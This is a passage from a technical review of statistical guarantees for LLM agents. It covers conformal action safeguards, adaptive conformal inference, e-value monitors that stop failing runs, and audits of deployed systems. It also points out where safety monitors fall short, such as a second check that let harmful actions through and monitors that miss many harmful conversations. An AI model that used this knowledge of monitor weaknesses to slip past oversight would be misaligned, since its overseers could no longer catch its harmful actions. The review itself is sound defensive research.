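Even the guarantee for each proposed action requires exchangeable steps. Feng and colleagues keep all steps of a run in the same part of the data, so that nearly identical steps don't appear in both calibration and testing. This is good practice, but steps within the calibration set still depend on each other. The calibration runs also come from agents without the safeguard. When the safeguard intervenes, an agent may then see different screens from those in the calibration runs. Feng and colleagues leave a tighter treatment of long runs to future work.

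In one test with 1,075 held-out steps and a 5% budget, the agent carried out 90.0% of proposed actions, and 2.42% of all proposals were both harmful and carried out. In another test with the same threshold, the figures were 93.3% and 5.67%, and the second figure exceeds the budget. This is probably because the second test also counts actions that the Diagnostician let through after the Guardian had stopped them. If both tests used the same steps, the Diagnostician released 36 actions, 35 of them harmful. The conformal bound covers only the Guardian's decisions, so a weak second check can push the rate of harmful actions over the budget.

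A developer could get a run-level guarantee from the same scores by having the agent hand over to a person at the first rejected action. For each calibration run without the safeguard, the developer would record the highest risk score up to and including the first harmful action, or infinity if the run has no harmful action. The safeguarded agent would carry out the first harmful action exactly when the threshold is at least as high as the recorded value. Runs with and without the safeguard are the same until the first rejection, so the reference-run argument applies again.

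With 300 calibration runs and a 5% budget, the developer would set the threshold just below the 15th smallest of these numbers. At most 14 calibration runs would then include a harmful action, and the expected rate for a new run would be at most 15/301, just under 5%. The guarantee would cover only what happens before the handover. An agent with many harmless actions that look risky would hand over often.

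### Do tool-use errors grow only linearly?

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, instead bound the total error over a run. They study language models that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside data and software. They conclude that errors grow linearly with the number of calls and that exponential growth is impossible.

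A distortion score compares the model's response at each call with the facts it should contain. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missing or wrong facts with a measure of difference in meaning. D(T) is the total over T calls. Since no call can add more than 1, D(T) cannot exceed T. Its expected value therefore grows at most linearly, even for an agent that gets everything wrong, so linear growth is not evidence of reliability.

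The chance of a failure-free run can fall quickly even when the expected number of failures grows only linearly. If each step independently has a 5% chance of failing, the expected number of failures reaches one after 20 steps, and only 36% of runs of that length have no failures.

The substantial part of the theorem concerns how far the total can rise above its average. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. The best prediction of D(T), updated after each call, is one. Azuma's inequality bounds how far a martingale can drift if each update is small. To limit the updates, Fan and colleagues assume that the effect of a changed response on later distortion fades geometrically, by a factor β per call in a simple chain. With probability at least 1−η, the total then exceeds its average by less than

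√(2T(1+C)² ln(1/η)), where C = a/(1−β),

and a, at most 1, measures how strongly one response affects the next ones.

With the paper's values of a = 1 and β = 0.7, (1+C)² is about 18.8. For ten calls at 95% confidence, the theorem's bound on the total distortion is 33.5 above its average, although the total can't be more than 10. In the paper's experiments, the average distortion was about 0.5 per call. At that rate, the bound is lower than the largest possible total only for runs of more than about 450 calls, and the longest runs in the experiments had 60.

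The limits that Fan and colleagues plot look much tighter because Fan and colleagues replace 18.8 with about 1.1 for ten calls, using a different formula. This formula does not follow from the theorem, but they support it with the finding that few runs crossed the limits. The plotted limits are still loose. For one model, the limit after ten calls was 9.15 out of a possible 10, while the measured average was 5.26.

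The same figures raise doubts about whether the error rate is constant. Fan and colleagues say they calculate the limit by multiplying the average distortion of the first call by ten and adding the allowance for chance, 8.1. A limit of 9.15 then implies a first-call distortion of about 0.1, a fifth of the average over the run. If they used the formula as stated, distortion rose sharply after the first call.

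The assumption that errors fade matters most for real agents. Fan and colleagues check it by measuring how the correlation between distortions falls as the number of calls between them grows, and estimate β at 0.68 to 0.71. But they set the probability that each new query depended on earlier ones (0.7 in the standard case), so their experiment largely built in the pattern they found. The tools also only looked up stored facts and market prices, and always gave the same result for the same query, so no error could change the environment.

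They also report that giving more weight to meaning reduces distortion by 80%, but the weighting changes how they score the responses, not what the agent does. They recommend checking against an authoritative source about every nine calls because, with β = 0.7, they assume an error's influence falls below 5% by then. That assumption fails if an agent copies a wrong account number into every later call. If the agent has already sent a payment to that account, a check at the ninth call comes too late.

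## Recalibrating and stopping while the system runs

All the thresholds so far come from data the developer collected before deployment, and they remain valid only while new tasks resemble those data. A developer who learns the true answers afterwards can keep adjusting the threshold as the system runs. The resulting guarantee doesn't need exchangeability, but it covers the average over a long period rather than any particular run.

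### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the standard method, known as ACI. The system keeps a working error level α_t, which may differ from the target α. At step t, it builds the prediction set as if its error budget were α_t. When the true answer arrives, it sets err_t to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and updates

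α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With a target error rate of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each covered answer raises the level by 0.05 points, so nine covered answers balance one miss, which matches the 10% target.

The proof has two steps. First, the level can't drift far. If it falls below 0, the prediction set contains every possible answer, so the next step can't miss and the level rises. If it climbs above 1, the set is empty, so the next step must miss and the level falls. Each update is smaller than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1+γ. Second, adding up the updates over T steps gives

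α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses).

The left side is bounded, so dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any sequence of data, including one that an adversary chooses or that the agent's own actions have shaped.

For γ = 0.005 and α₁ = 0.1, the right side is 0.905/(0.005T). The miss rate is therefore within 0.181 of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.018 after 10,000.

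The same proof gives a tighter bound for a user who worries only about too many misses. Excess misses push the level down, and it starts only 0.1 above zero. The number of misses therefore exceeds αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, or 21. With a 10% target, the miss rate is at most 12.1% after 1,000 steps and 10.2% after 10,000.

### Clusters of misses

Twenty-one excess misses are enough to ruin a run. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the level falls below zero only after 23 consecutive misses, so a 20-step agent could miss at every step of its first run without violating the bound.

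Later clusters of misses can be much larger. Suppose tasks become steadily easier and the system goes 1,800 steps without a miss. As the level climbs from 0.1 to 1, the prediction sets shrink. If the tasks then suddenly become hard, the system can miss more than 220 times in a row, enough to fill 11 consecutive runs, and its overall miss rate is still only 11%.

Average coverage can also meet its target when the prediction sets are useless. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, point out that a method can reach 90% coverage by returning an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

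Developers should therefore also check coverage over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès measured it over windows of 500 trading days for forecasts of stock volatility. The coverage of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) varied about as much as it would if each forecast had an independent 90% chance of covering the true value. The coverage of a method with a fixed error level fell far below 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

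When conditions are stable, strict control of the average miss rate can make prediction sets larger than they need to be. Suppose a predictor misses with probability exactly 10% at every step, independently. Over 10,000 steps, the number of misses has a standard deviation of 30, so it exceeds 1,021 about a quarter of the time by chance. ACI never allows that many misses, so it sometimes has to enlarge its sets only to offset chance misses.

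Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when enforcing long-run coverage must make coverage at individual steps less accurate. They require the miss rate over T steps to stay within κT^(−β) of the target for every data sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β is stricter. If β is at most 1/2, some algorithm can meet this requirement and, when the data are i.i.d., still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction at individual steps up to a constant factor. If β is above 1/2, the total error in step-by-step coverage must grow at least as fast as T^β. ACI with a fixed step size has β = 1, and its coverage at individual steps keeps fluctuating. Gui and colleagues instead run ordinary split conformal prediction and override it only when the count of misses is about to leave the permitted range.

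### Adding long-run averages across components

Long-run averages add up just as error probabilities do. Over T steps, the number of steps on which some component misses is at most the components' total number of misses, so

rate of "some component missed" ≤ the sum of the components' miss rates.

This is the union bound applied to counts, and it also needs no assumption about the data. The finite-time allowances add too. If three components each run ACI with a target and starting level of 3.33% and γ = 0.005, each can have at most 7.7 excess misses, for a total of 23. Over 1,000 steps, at most 12.3% of steps include a miss by at least one component.

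The components' miss rates must all be measured over the same steps before they are added. A component that runs on a tenth of the steps and misses on 5% of its calls adds 0.5% to the sum. Each component also needs its own labels, because its level can't adjust without them.

These are still rates per step, not per run. To keep the long-term failure rate of 20-step runs below 10%, the developer would need a target of 0.5% per step. Alternatively, the developer can combine ACI with run-level calibration by keeping the threshold fixed during each run and updating it once at the end, setting err = 1 if any step missed. The 10% target then applies directly to runs, but the system needs 1,000 runs to make 1,000 updates.

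### Late and missing labels

Each ACI update depends on whether the last set missed, which is often known only later, for example when a customer notices a wrong booking. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version for labels that arrive τ steps late. Its level at step t depends only on the level and result at step t − τ, so the method amounts to τ separate copies of ACI, each updated every τ steps. Each copy has its own allowance for excess misses, and the bound on the error in coverage is τ times as large as without the delay. With a delay of 20 steps and the same settings as before, the first 460 steps could all be misses.

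Huang and Qiu instead keep a single working level and update it with whichever label has just arrived. In their bound, the delay adds a term of about τ/T instead of multiplying the whole bound. A single level is therefore the better choice for a developer who cares about the worst case: it could miss on the first 42 steps, rather than the first 460, by the same calculation that gave 23 misses without delay.

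In practice, the effect of a delay depends on how fast conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory of the forecast errors, defined as the time their correlation takes to fall to 0.37. If the memory is about 100 steps, errors 20 steps apart have a correlation of 0.82, so a label that arrives 20 steps late is still informative. If the memory is six steps, the correlation is 0.04. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory explained performance well when the errors were correlated over time. It explained less when only the size of the errors was correlated, or when the process switched between regimes.

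Some labels never arrive. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) handles this by updating only when a label arrives and dividing the update by p_t, the probability of observing it:

α_{t+1} = α_t + (γ/p_t)(α − err_t).

The developer can label a random 10% of steps and make each update ten times as large, so that the level still moves by the right amount on average. But a single labelled miss then lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points, so the prediction sets vary much more in size. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also gives a finite-time coverage guarantee that holds for any data sequence when labels are revealed with a fixed probability.

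The correction requires p_t to be known and above zero, and observation must not depend on whether the set missed. User complaints don't meet these requirements, because users complain mostly about errors. Answers to an agent's requests for help don't meet them either. A planner like KnowNo asks a person only when its set contains several options, so it gets no label when its set contains a single wrong action, which is the most dangerous kind of miss. A developer therefore also has to label some of the steps where the planner didn't ask for help.

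### Weights for changes the system causes

ACI reacts to misses after they happen. Weighted conformal prediction tries to prevent them by giving more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, analyse weights that the developer fixes in advance. Example i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the new example gets weight 1. Dividing by the total gives normalised weights w̃_i, and the threshold is the smallest score at which the normalised weights of the calibration examples add up to 1−α. In the form that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives, the guarantee is

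coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_i,

where d_i is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the data and the distribution after swapping example i with the new one. For exchangeable data, every d_i is zero.

Suppose a developer has 500 calibration examples from before a software update, each with distance d_i = 0.2, and 500 from after it, each with d_i = 0. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%. If the old examples get a weight of 0.1 and the new ones keep a weight of 1, it falls only to 88.2%. In practice, nobody knows these distances, so the developer can use the bound to choose sensible weights but not to calculate a reliable coverage level.

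Fixed weights are also unsuitable when the system's own choices, based on earlier data, determine its next input. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, derive the exact weights for this case. Imagine seeing all n+1 examples without knowing their order. The weight of example i is the probability that it came last:

weight of i = (total probability of orderings with i last) / (total probability of all orderings).

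Under exchangeability, every ordering is equally likely, so every weight is 1/(n+1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. Without exchangeability, the formula still guarantees 1−α coverage for any joint distribution with a density, provided the formula can be computed.

Prinster and colleagues make the calculation feasible for systems that choose their own inputs, such as a model that proposes the next protein to test. They assume that the relation between input and answer never changes, so its probabilities cancel in the fraction. This leaves only the probability that the system chose each input, which the developer knows because the system chose by an explicit formula. Even so, with n initial examples and t choices, the computation needed for exact weights grows like (n+1)(n+2)…(n+t). With 100 initial examples and five choices, this product is already more than 11 billion.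 They therefore use only the last few choices, which makes the weights approximate.

In a test with 70 rounds of active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled, this approximation kept coverage at the target while ACI and unweighted conformal prediction fell below it. ACI's guarantee is too weak over 70 steps to rule out such a shortfall. In the protein experiments, the weighted intervals also kept their coverage but were occasionally infinite. This happens when the new input is so unlike the calibration data that it receives most of the weight.

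A language-model agent rarely meets these conditions. Its next input might be a web page or an email, whose probability depends on the website or sender as well as on the agent. If websites and senders behave the same way in calibration and in use, their probabilities cancel in the weight for a whole run. The weight is then the product, over all steps, of the ratio of the agent's action probability under the new system to that under the old one. This product can become large. If the new system is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 actions, the run gets a weight of about 38, and a few such runs can determine the threshold.

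Developers without access to the action probabilities would have to estimate the ratios from data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this is difficult and ill-posed in high dimensions, and that estimation errors invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also requires that the correct answer for a given input stay the same. This assumption fails if the input is only the current screen and the right action depends on something the agent did earlier.

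### Spending a budget over unlimited time

A developer who monitors a system usually wants to check the evidence after every step and stop as soon as something seems wrong. Ordinary tests don't allow this because the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

If the number of checks is known, the union bound solves the problem with a share of δ/20 for each. If the system may run indefinitely, the developer can use shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, giving check m a share of

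δ_m = 6δ/(π²m²)

spends exactly δ over infinitely many checks. For δ = 5%, the first check gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. By the union bound, the probability that any check ever fails is at most 5%, so the developer can stop whenever they like.

Repeated checks moderately widen confidence intervals whose width depends on the square root of log(1/δ_m). At the 100th check, such an interval is 1.9 times as wide as it would be for a single check on the same data.

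*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) uses this series to decide when a language model has given a stable answer. Three agents, called Worker, Risk and Legal, examine a message in turn. Each can label it safe or unsafe, or escalate it to the next agent, and a person reviews it if all three escalate. An agent samples the model repeatedly and rules out a label once that label's confidence interval lies entirely below the leading label's. If more than one label remains when the sampling budget runs out, the agent escalates.

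With probability at least 1−δ, an agent never rules out its "best" label, defined as the one the model would give most often if sampled many times. That label can be wrong, so a model that confidently calls every message from a person at risk "safe" still satisfies the guarantee. The proof assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution and that a single label is the most frequent.

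The experiments show that a stable answer can still be wrong. On 161 examples about suicide and self-harm, a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the full system with a budget of 100 samples per agent both labelled 28.3% of unsafe examples as safe. The full system wrongly flagged 9.5% of safe examples, compared with 15.9% for the single call, but that is about four examples instead of seven. On Reddit posts, every version that reached decisions missed the same five of 50 posts from a forum about suicide. Karnam and Joshi attribute many of the misses to doubtful labels, which may be right, but more sampling would not fix the rest either.

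The system made 77 to 89 calls per message because of its confidence formula. At δ = 5%, ruling out the other labels takes 24 samples for each of the three labels, or 72 calls, even if the model always gives the same answer. This would explain why the system escalated every message when it was limited to 50 calls. Every call gives evidence about all three labels, so counting it for all of them would cut the minimum to 24 calls.

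Karnam and Joshi also conclude that errors grow only logarithmically with the number of patients. In their proof, they measure errors against an ideal policy that has access to the answer the model would give most often, so they leave out cases where that answer is wrong. If the system keeps missing 28% of unsafe messages, the number of misses will grow in proportion to the number of unsafe messages.

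### E-values and Ville's inequality

Splitting δ among checks treats each check as a separate chance to fail, although successive checks share most of their data. E-values avoid the split by accumulating evidence in one number. An e-value for a hypothesis is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

Betting gives a useful picture. The developer starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis "this system misses on at most 5% of steps, whatever has happened so far". If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or worse, so the developer can't expect to gain. A large fortune is therefore evidence against it. If M_t is the fortune after step t, Ville's inequality states that, under the hypothesis,

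Pr(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the developer stops betting once their fortune reaches $1/α. Their expected fortune is still at most $1. If they reach $1/α with probability p, those cases contribute at least $p/α to the expected fortune, so p is at most α. This bound holds across all steps together, so the developer doesn't need to divide α among them.

For a bet that pays off if the true miss rate is about 20%, multiply the fortune by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each miss and by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 otherwise. At a miss rate of 5%, the expected factor is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1, so the bet is fair. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the alarm sounds at a fortune of 20:

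| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fortune | 0.84 | 0.71 | 2.84 | 2.39 | 9.55 | 8.05 | 6.78 | 27.1 |

The alarm sounds at step 8. If the system's true miss rate were 20%, the alarm would typically take about 21 steps to sound. A system that misses on at most 5% of steps has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, however long it runs.

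This test also needs a label for every step it counts. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), on monitoring retrieval systems, proves that late labels do no harm if the delay does not depend on the outcome. The monitor processes labels in order of arrival and fixes each bet before seeing the labels it applies to. The delay does depend on the outcome if correct payments are confirmed at once but wrong ones are discovered only at the end of the month.

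### Stopping agents that are going to fail

Most agents get no labels during a run, but many have a verifier, a model that scores each action. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn these scores into a sequential test of the hypothesis "this run will succeed". After each step, the method computes

M_t = (probability density of the scores so far in failed runs) / (density in successful runs).

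If the densities are exact, this ratio is a fair bet against success, and its logarithm grows faster on average in failing runs than that of any other such bet. Ville's inequality then implies that stopping the agent when M_t reaches 1/α would stop at most a fraction α of successful runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio with a simple classifier at each step. An estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, so they don't rely on Ville's threshold alone. They record the highest M_t in each successful calibration run and apply a binomial PAC threshold to these maxima. This is run-level calibration again, so the guarantee comes from whole runs being independent draws from the same distribution, and e-value theory is used only to choose a good score. As usual, a 10% rate with 95% confidence requires at least 29 examples, but here only successful runs count. On one dataset, stopping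 runs that were predicted to fail kept 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses an even simpler score. It raises an alarm as soon as the raw verifier score falls below one calibrated threshold. They tested it on mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. With a PAC threshold, the monitor caught about as many wrong solutions as the PAC version of E-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution.

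An "anytime" version of E-valuator, which relies on Ville's inequality, raised more false alarms than permitted on Mistral when the limit was 5% or 10%. Errors in the estimated densities would explain this. For agents with enough calibration runs, the plain threshold seems the better default.

These tests limit false alarms, which protects successful runs from interruption. They don't limit the number of failures that go unnoticed, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm passes. If 30% of runs fail and the monitor catches 80% of them, 6% of all runs still fail without warning. Developers can bound missed failures instead by calibrating on failed runs, but the false-alarm rate is then uncontrolled, and the monitor's usefulness depends on the verifier's quality. On conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught fewer than 80% of the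 harmful ones at every false-alarm rate they tested.

### Acting or deferring during a debate

A system can also use repeated checks to decide when an answer is good enough to act on. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) have three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system calculates the average probability the models give to the leading answer and that answer's margin over the second. It then finds the 128, 256 or 512 calibration debates most similar on these two values and calculates how often their leading answers were right.

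From that success rate it subtracts one allowance for differences between the debates and another for chance. If the result is at least 1−α for any of the three group sizes, the system acts. If it never is, a person decides. The probability of acting on a wrong answer is at most

β = δ + α + ε,

where δ covers bad luck in the calibration data, α is the error rate accepted when acting, and ε is the information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The union bound splits δ among the 12 combinations of round and group size. It doesn't have to split α, because the system acts at most once per question.

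Wang and colleagues state plainly that this guarantee is not distribution-free. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable.
2. The answer and the two summary numbers depend only on the debate so far.
3. The first allowance really covers how much accuracy varies among similar debates.
4. The two numbers overstate the chance of being right by at most ε, compared with the full debate.

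The last two are extra requirements for a guarantee about particular debates. Wang and colleagues set ε at 2% and offer diagnostics that can reveal a bad choice but can't confirm a good one. If an assumption fails with some probability, that probability adds to β.

The allowance for chance also sets a minimum budget. With δ = 3% and a group of 512 similar debates, the allowance is 7.6 percentage points. Even if all 512 had ended correctly, the system could act only if α were at least 7.6%, which makes β at least 12.6%, so a component given a third of a 10% budget could never act.

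The budgets in the main experiments were much larger:

| Benchmark | Error rate if the system always answers | Budget β | Questions answered | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 76% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84% | 3.0% |

A system that answers every question after the last round would also have met every budget, because its error rate is lower than all of them. Wang and colleagues emphasise that their method used only 9% to 12% of each budget, but this mostly reflects how they set the budgets, which they chose on training data so that the method would use at most 10%.

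A plain confidence threshold, tuned to answer the same share of questions, had accuracy within half a percentage point of the method's. The local bounds did make the system cautious where data were scarce. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with only 756 questions, it answered any questions itself in just two of ten random splits of the data and left every question to a person in the other eight.

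## Auditing the system that is deployed

After calibration, a developer has one system with fixed thresholds and wants to know how often it fails. A marginal guarantee does not bound that system's failure rate, because it averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn.

### Marginal and realised risk

Li distinguishes realised risk from marginal risk. Let θ denote all the random outcomes of training and calibration, and let R(θ) be the failure rate of the resulting chain. The realised risk is R(θ) for the chain in use, and the marginal risk is the average of R(θ) over every chain the same procedure could have produced. When the stages have only marginal guarantees, adding their error budgets bounds only the marginal risk.

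A deployed system's realised risk can easily exceed its budget even when the average risk over calibration sets does not. Suppose a chain has two stages, each given a 5% share of a 10% error budget and calibrated on 500 examples. Each stage's realised error rate then has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the chain may well fail on more than 10% of inputs.

Li calibrated each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset five times, which gave 60 realised chains, and computed an upper limit on each chain's failure rate. Only 38 of the 60 limits were below 10%, although the marginal guarantee applied to every chain. The other 22 chains may still have had failure rates of 10% or less, since an upper limit includes a margin for chance. Some probably exceeded 10%, because the five LLaMA-3 8B chains for denial-of-service attacks failed on 10.6% of test inputs on average.

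PAC guarantees for the components do bound the realised risk. So does Li's certificate for a frozen chain, meaning one that nobody changes after the audit:

R(θ) ≤ U₁ + … + U_K − (the sum of the L_ij along the best spanning tree).

Here U_k is an upper confidence limit on component k's error rate, and L_ij is a lower confidence limit on the overlap between components i and j. If the upper limits all hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − δ_p, and the lower limits all do so with confidence 1 − δ_q, the certificate holds with confidence 1 − δ_p − δ_q.

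Each upper limit needs its own margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest formula for this margin, √(ln(K/δ_p)/(2n)). With K = 3 components, n = 3,000 examples and δ_p = 2.5%, each margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the three together use up 8.5 points of a 10% budget. Exact binomial limits have smaller margins, but these still add up across components.

### Counting failures of the whole system

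The simplest audit needs only one limit:

1. Freeze the model, prompts, tools, thresholds and the rules for asking a person.
2. Draw n fresh tasks independently from those the system will face in use.
3. Run the system once on each task and count the failures, m.
4. Find the error rate at which m or fewer failures would have probability δ. With confidence 1 − δ, the system's true error rate is no higher.

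The runs have to be independent of each other, but the components can depend on each other in any way because the audit evaluates the system as a whole.

If no run fails, the calculation is short. A system with error rate ε completes n runs without a failure with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, so the developer needs (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. At 95% confidence, 299 clean runs support an error rate below 1%, 2,995 support 0.1%, and 29,956 support 0.01%. Each failure the developer allows raises the number of runs:

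| Failures allowed | Runs to support an error rate below 10% | Runs to support an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. Suppose they plan 299 runs, see one failure, and then extend the audit to 473 runs in the hope of seeing no more. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass this two-stage audit 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

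A good system can also fail the audit. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it completes 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it succeeds only 74% of the time. The number of runs therefore depends on the gap between the true error rate and the target, which Li calls γ. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Li shows that a system passes with probability at least 1 − β if

n ≥ (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β))² / (2γ²).

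For a true error rate of 8%, a 10% target and δ = β = 5%, this gives about 15,000 runs. An exact binomial test needs only 2,226, and the system passes if at most 199 of them fail. The table gives the same comparison for other true error rates.

| True error rate | Runs, Hoeffding condition | Runs, exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,397 | about 300 |
| 8% | 14,979 | 2,226 |
| 9% | 59,915 | about 9,300 |

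Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than needed here for two reasons. It allows for the largest variance a pass/fail result can have, which is three times the variance at these error rates, and its tail bound is also loose. Li describes the condition as sufficient, not necessary, and proves that any valid method needs at least about 635 runs in the 8% case. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs required under either formula, so improving the system often takes less work than enlarging the audit.

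### What component guarantees still add

Once a developer has an end-to-end audit, component guarantees rarely improve the bound. To certify a miss rate of at most 1% for a three-component chain by adding PAC guarantees, a developer would need at least 1,227 examples without a miss for each component, compared with 299 runs of the whole chain without a miss.

The component guarantees are still useful for building the system. An audit can only pass or fail thresholds that have already been chosen, so the developer needs calibration to find thresholds worth auditing. The component error rates also help the developer plan how many runs to audit. If they add up to 8% and the target is 10%, 2,226 runs should usually be enough.

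Component guarantees also reduce the work needed after some changes. If a developer replaces the last component of a chain, the bounds on the earlier components still hold, so the developer can calibrate only the new component and add its error rate to theirs.

Finally, prediction sets give information about individual inputs that a single failure rate does not. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends auditing a calibrated classifier with a table that counts how often each possible prediction set occurs with each true label. With two labels, there are four possible sets, so the table has eight cells. Coverage, the abstention rate and the rate of confident errors can all be computed from sums of cells.

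Coverage alone doesn't determine how often a system returns an empty set or a single wrong label. Suppose two classifiers each leave the correct label out of their prediction sets on 100 of 1,000 audited inputs, so both have 90% coverage. The first returns an empty set every time it misses, so the system can pass those inputs to a person. The second returns a single wrong label every time, and the system acts on it. The developer can compute exact binomial confidence limits for any rate named before the audit. For the limits on several rates to hold together, the developer can split the allowed failure probability δ among them.

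### Li's cross-dataset test

An audit applies only to inputs like the ones it sampled. To test how badly calibration can fail on other inputs, Li ran the stage that classifies network traffic on traffic from the other dataset, with its weights and threshold unchanged. Testing six models in both directions gave 12 tests of 2,000 examples each. Li did not test the second stage because the two datasets have different attack variants.

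The prediction sets missed the true category on every example in all 12 tests, so coverage was zero even for the most accurate model, whose top answer was right on 78% of the new traffic. The least accurate model's top answer was right on 0.6%.

This happened because the models were almost certain of their answers on familiar traffic, so calibration set very strict thresholds. For Qwen-3 32B in one direction, a category needed a probability of at least 98.8% to enter the prediction set. On the new traffic, the true category never had a probability above 86.6%.

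The failure was easy to see without labels because between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty, compared with about 4% on familiar traffic. An operator who tracked empty sets would have noticed within a few dozen inputs. A system that hands over to a person whenever a set is empty would have made few wrong decisions, but it would have been useless because it would have handed over almost every input.

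Other kinds of change may give no such warning, because a model that is confidently wrong on new inputs returns ordinary single-label sets. This happened occasionally even here. For Gemma-2 9B in one direction, about 4% of the sets were not empty, and every one of those non-empty sets was wrong. A low rate of empty sets is therefore poor evidence that calibration still holds. Developers also need some fresh labels, which adaptive methods require anyway.

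### What voids an audit

A change in the system voids an audit even if the inputs stay the same. Developers can detect changes to their own prompts, tools and thresholds by recording a hash (a short fingerprint) of each file and comparing it before every run.

A model behind a vendor's API is harder to check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test that requests single tokens and compares the returned probabilities over time. Hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months suggested that undisclosed changes are widespread. The vendors' true update history was unknown, so the test flagged only very large jumps. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model that compliance documents describe may not be the one customers are using.

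A developer who knows about an update can compare the two versions to see how much it matters. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which the versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering or escalating. Comparing complete results is more informative, because it also detects cases where both versions answer but only one is right. If both versions give identical results on 299 fresh tasks, then with 95% confidence they differ on less than 1% of tasks, so the new version's failure rate is less than one percentage point higher. This comparison needs no labels, but it suits results such as a booked flight better than free text, because a language model's wording varies even when nothing has changed.

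Reusing the calibration data also voids the audit. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% target, exactly 99 examples miss if no scores tie, so an audit on them would find an error rate of 9.9% whatever the true rate is. A measured rate that almost exactly matches the target is therefore a warning sign, as are task identifiers that appear in both datasets. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) states the general requirement that the audit sample must be independent of all selection decisions.

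An audit's stated confidence no longer holds if developers audit several versions and keep one that passes. If ten versions all have error rates at the allowed limit and each gets an independent audit at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Splitting the 5% failure probability δ evenly among the ten audits fixes this, but showing that a version's error rate is at most 1% then takes 528 error-free runs instead of 299.

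A threshold or pass mark dated later than the first results is a warning sign. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) guards against such late changes by freezing its protocol files and hashing the inputs to each phase. In one check, rerunning the analysis reproduced all 44,901 earlier decisions. A hash can show that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not what the person who recorded it had already seen.

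The choice of test cases matters just as much. Many agent benchmarks run the same tasks repeatedly, and a guarantee that counts these runs as independent can fail more often than its stated rate. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied certificates for an automatic judge that decides whether agents completed their tasks. On one set of web tasks, the standard certificate allowed the judge to decide 98% of runs with an error rate of at most 20%. The judge was supposed to exceed that limit at most 5% of the time, but when they resampled the tasks, it did so in 17.5% of samples. The 512 runs covered only 32 tasks and carried about as much information as 39 independent runs.

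The number of distinct tasks gives this problem away. Another of their datasets has 520 runs on only 13 terminal tasks.

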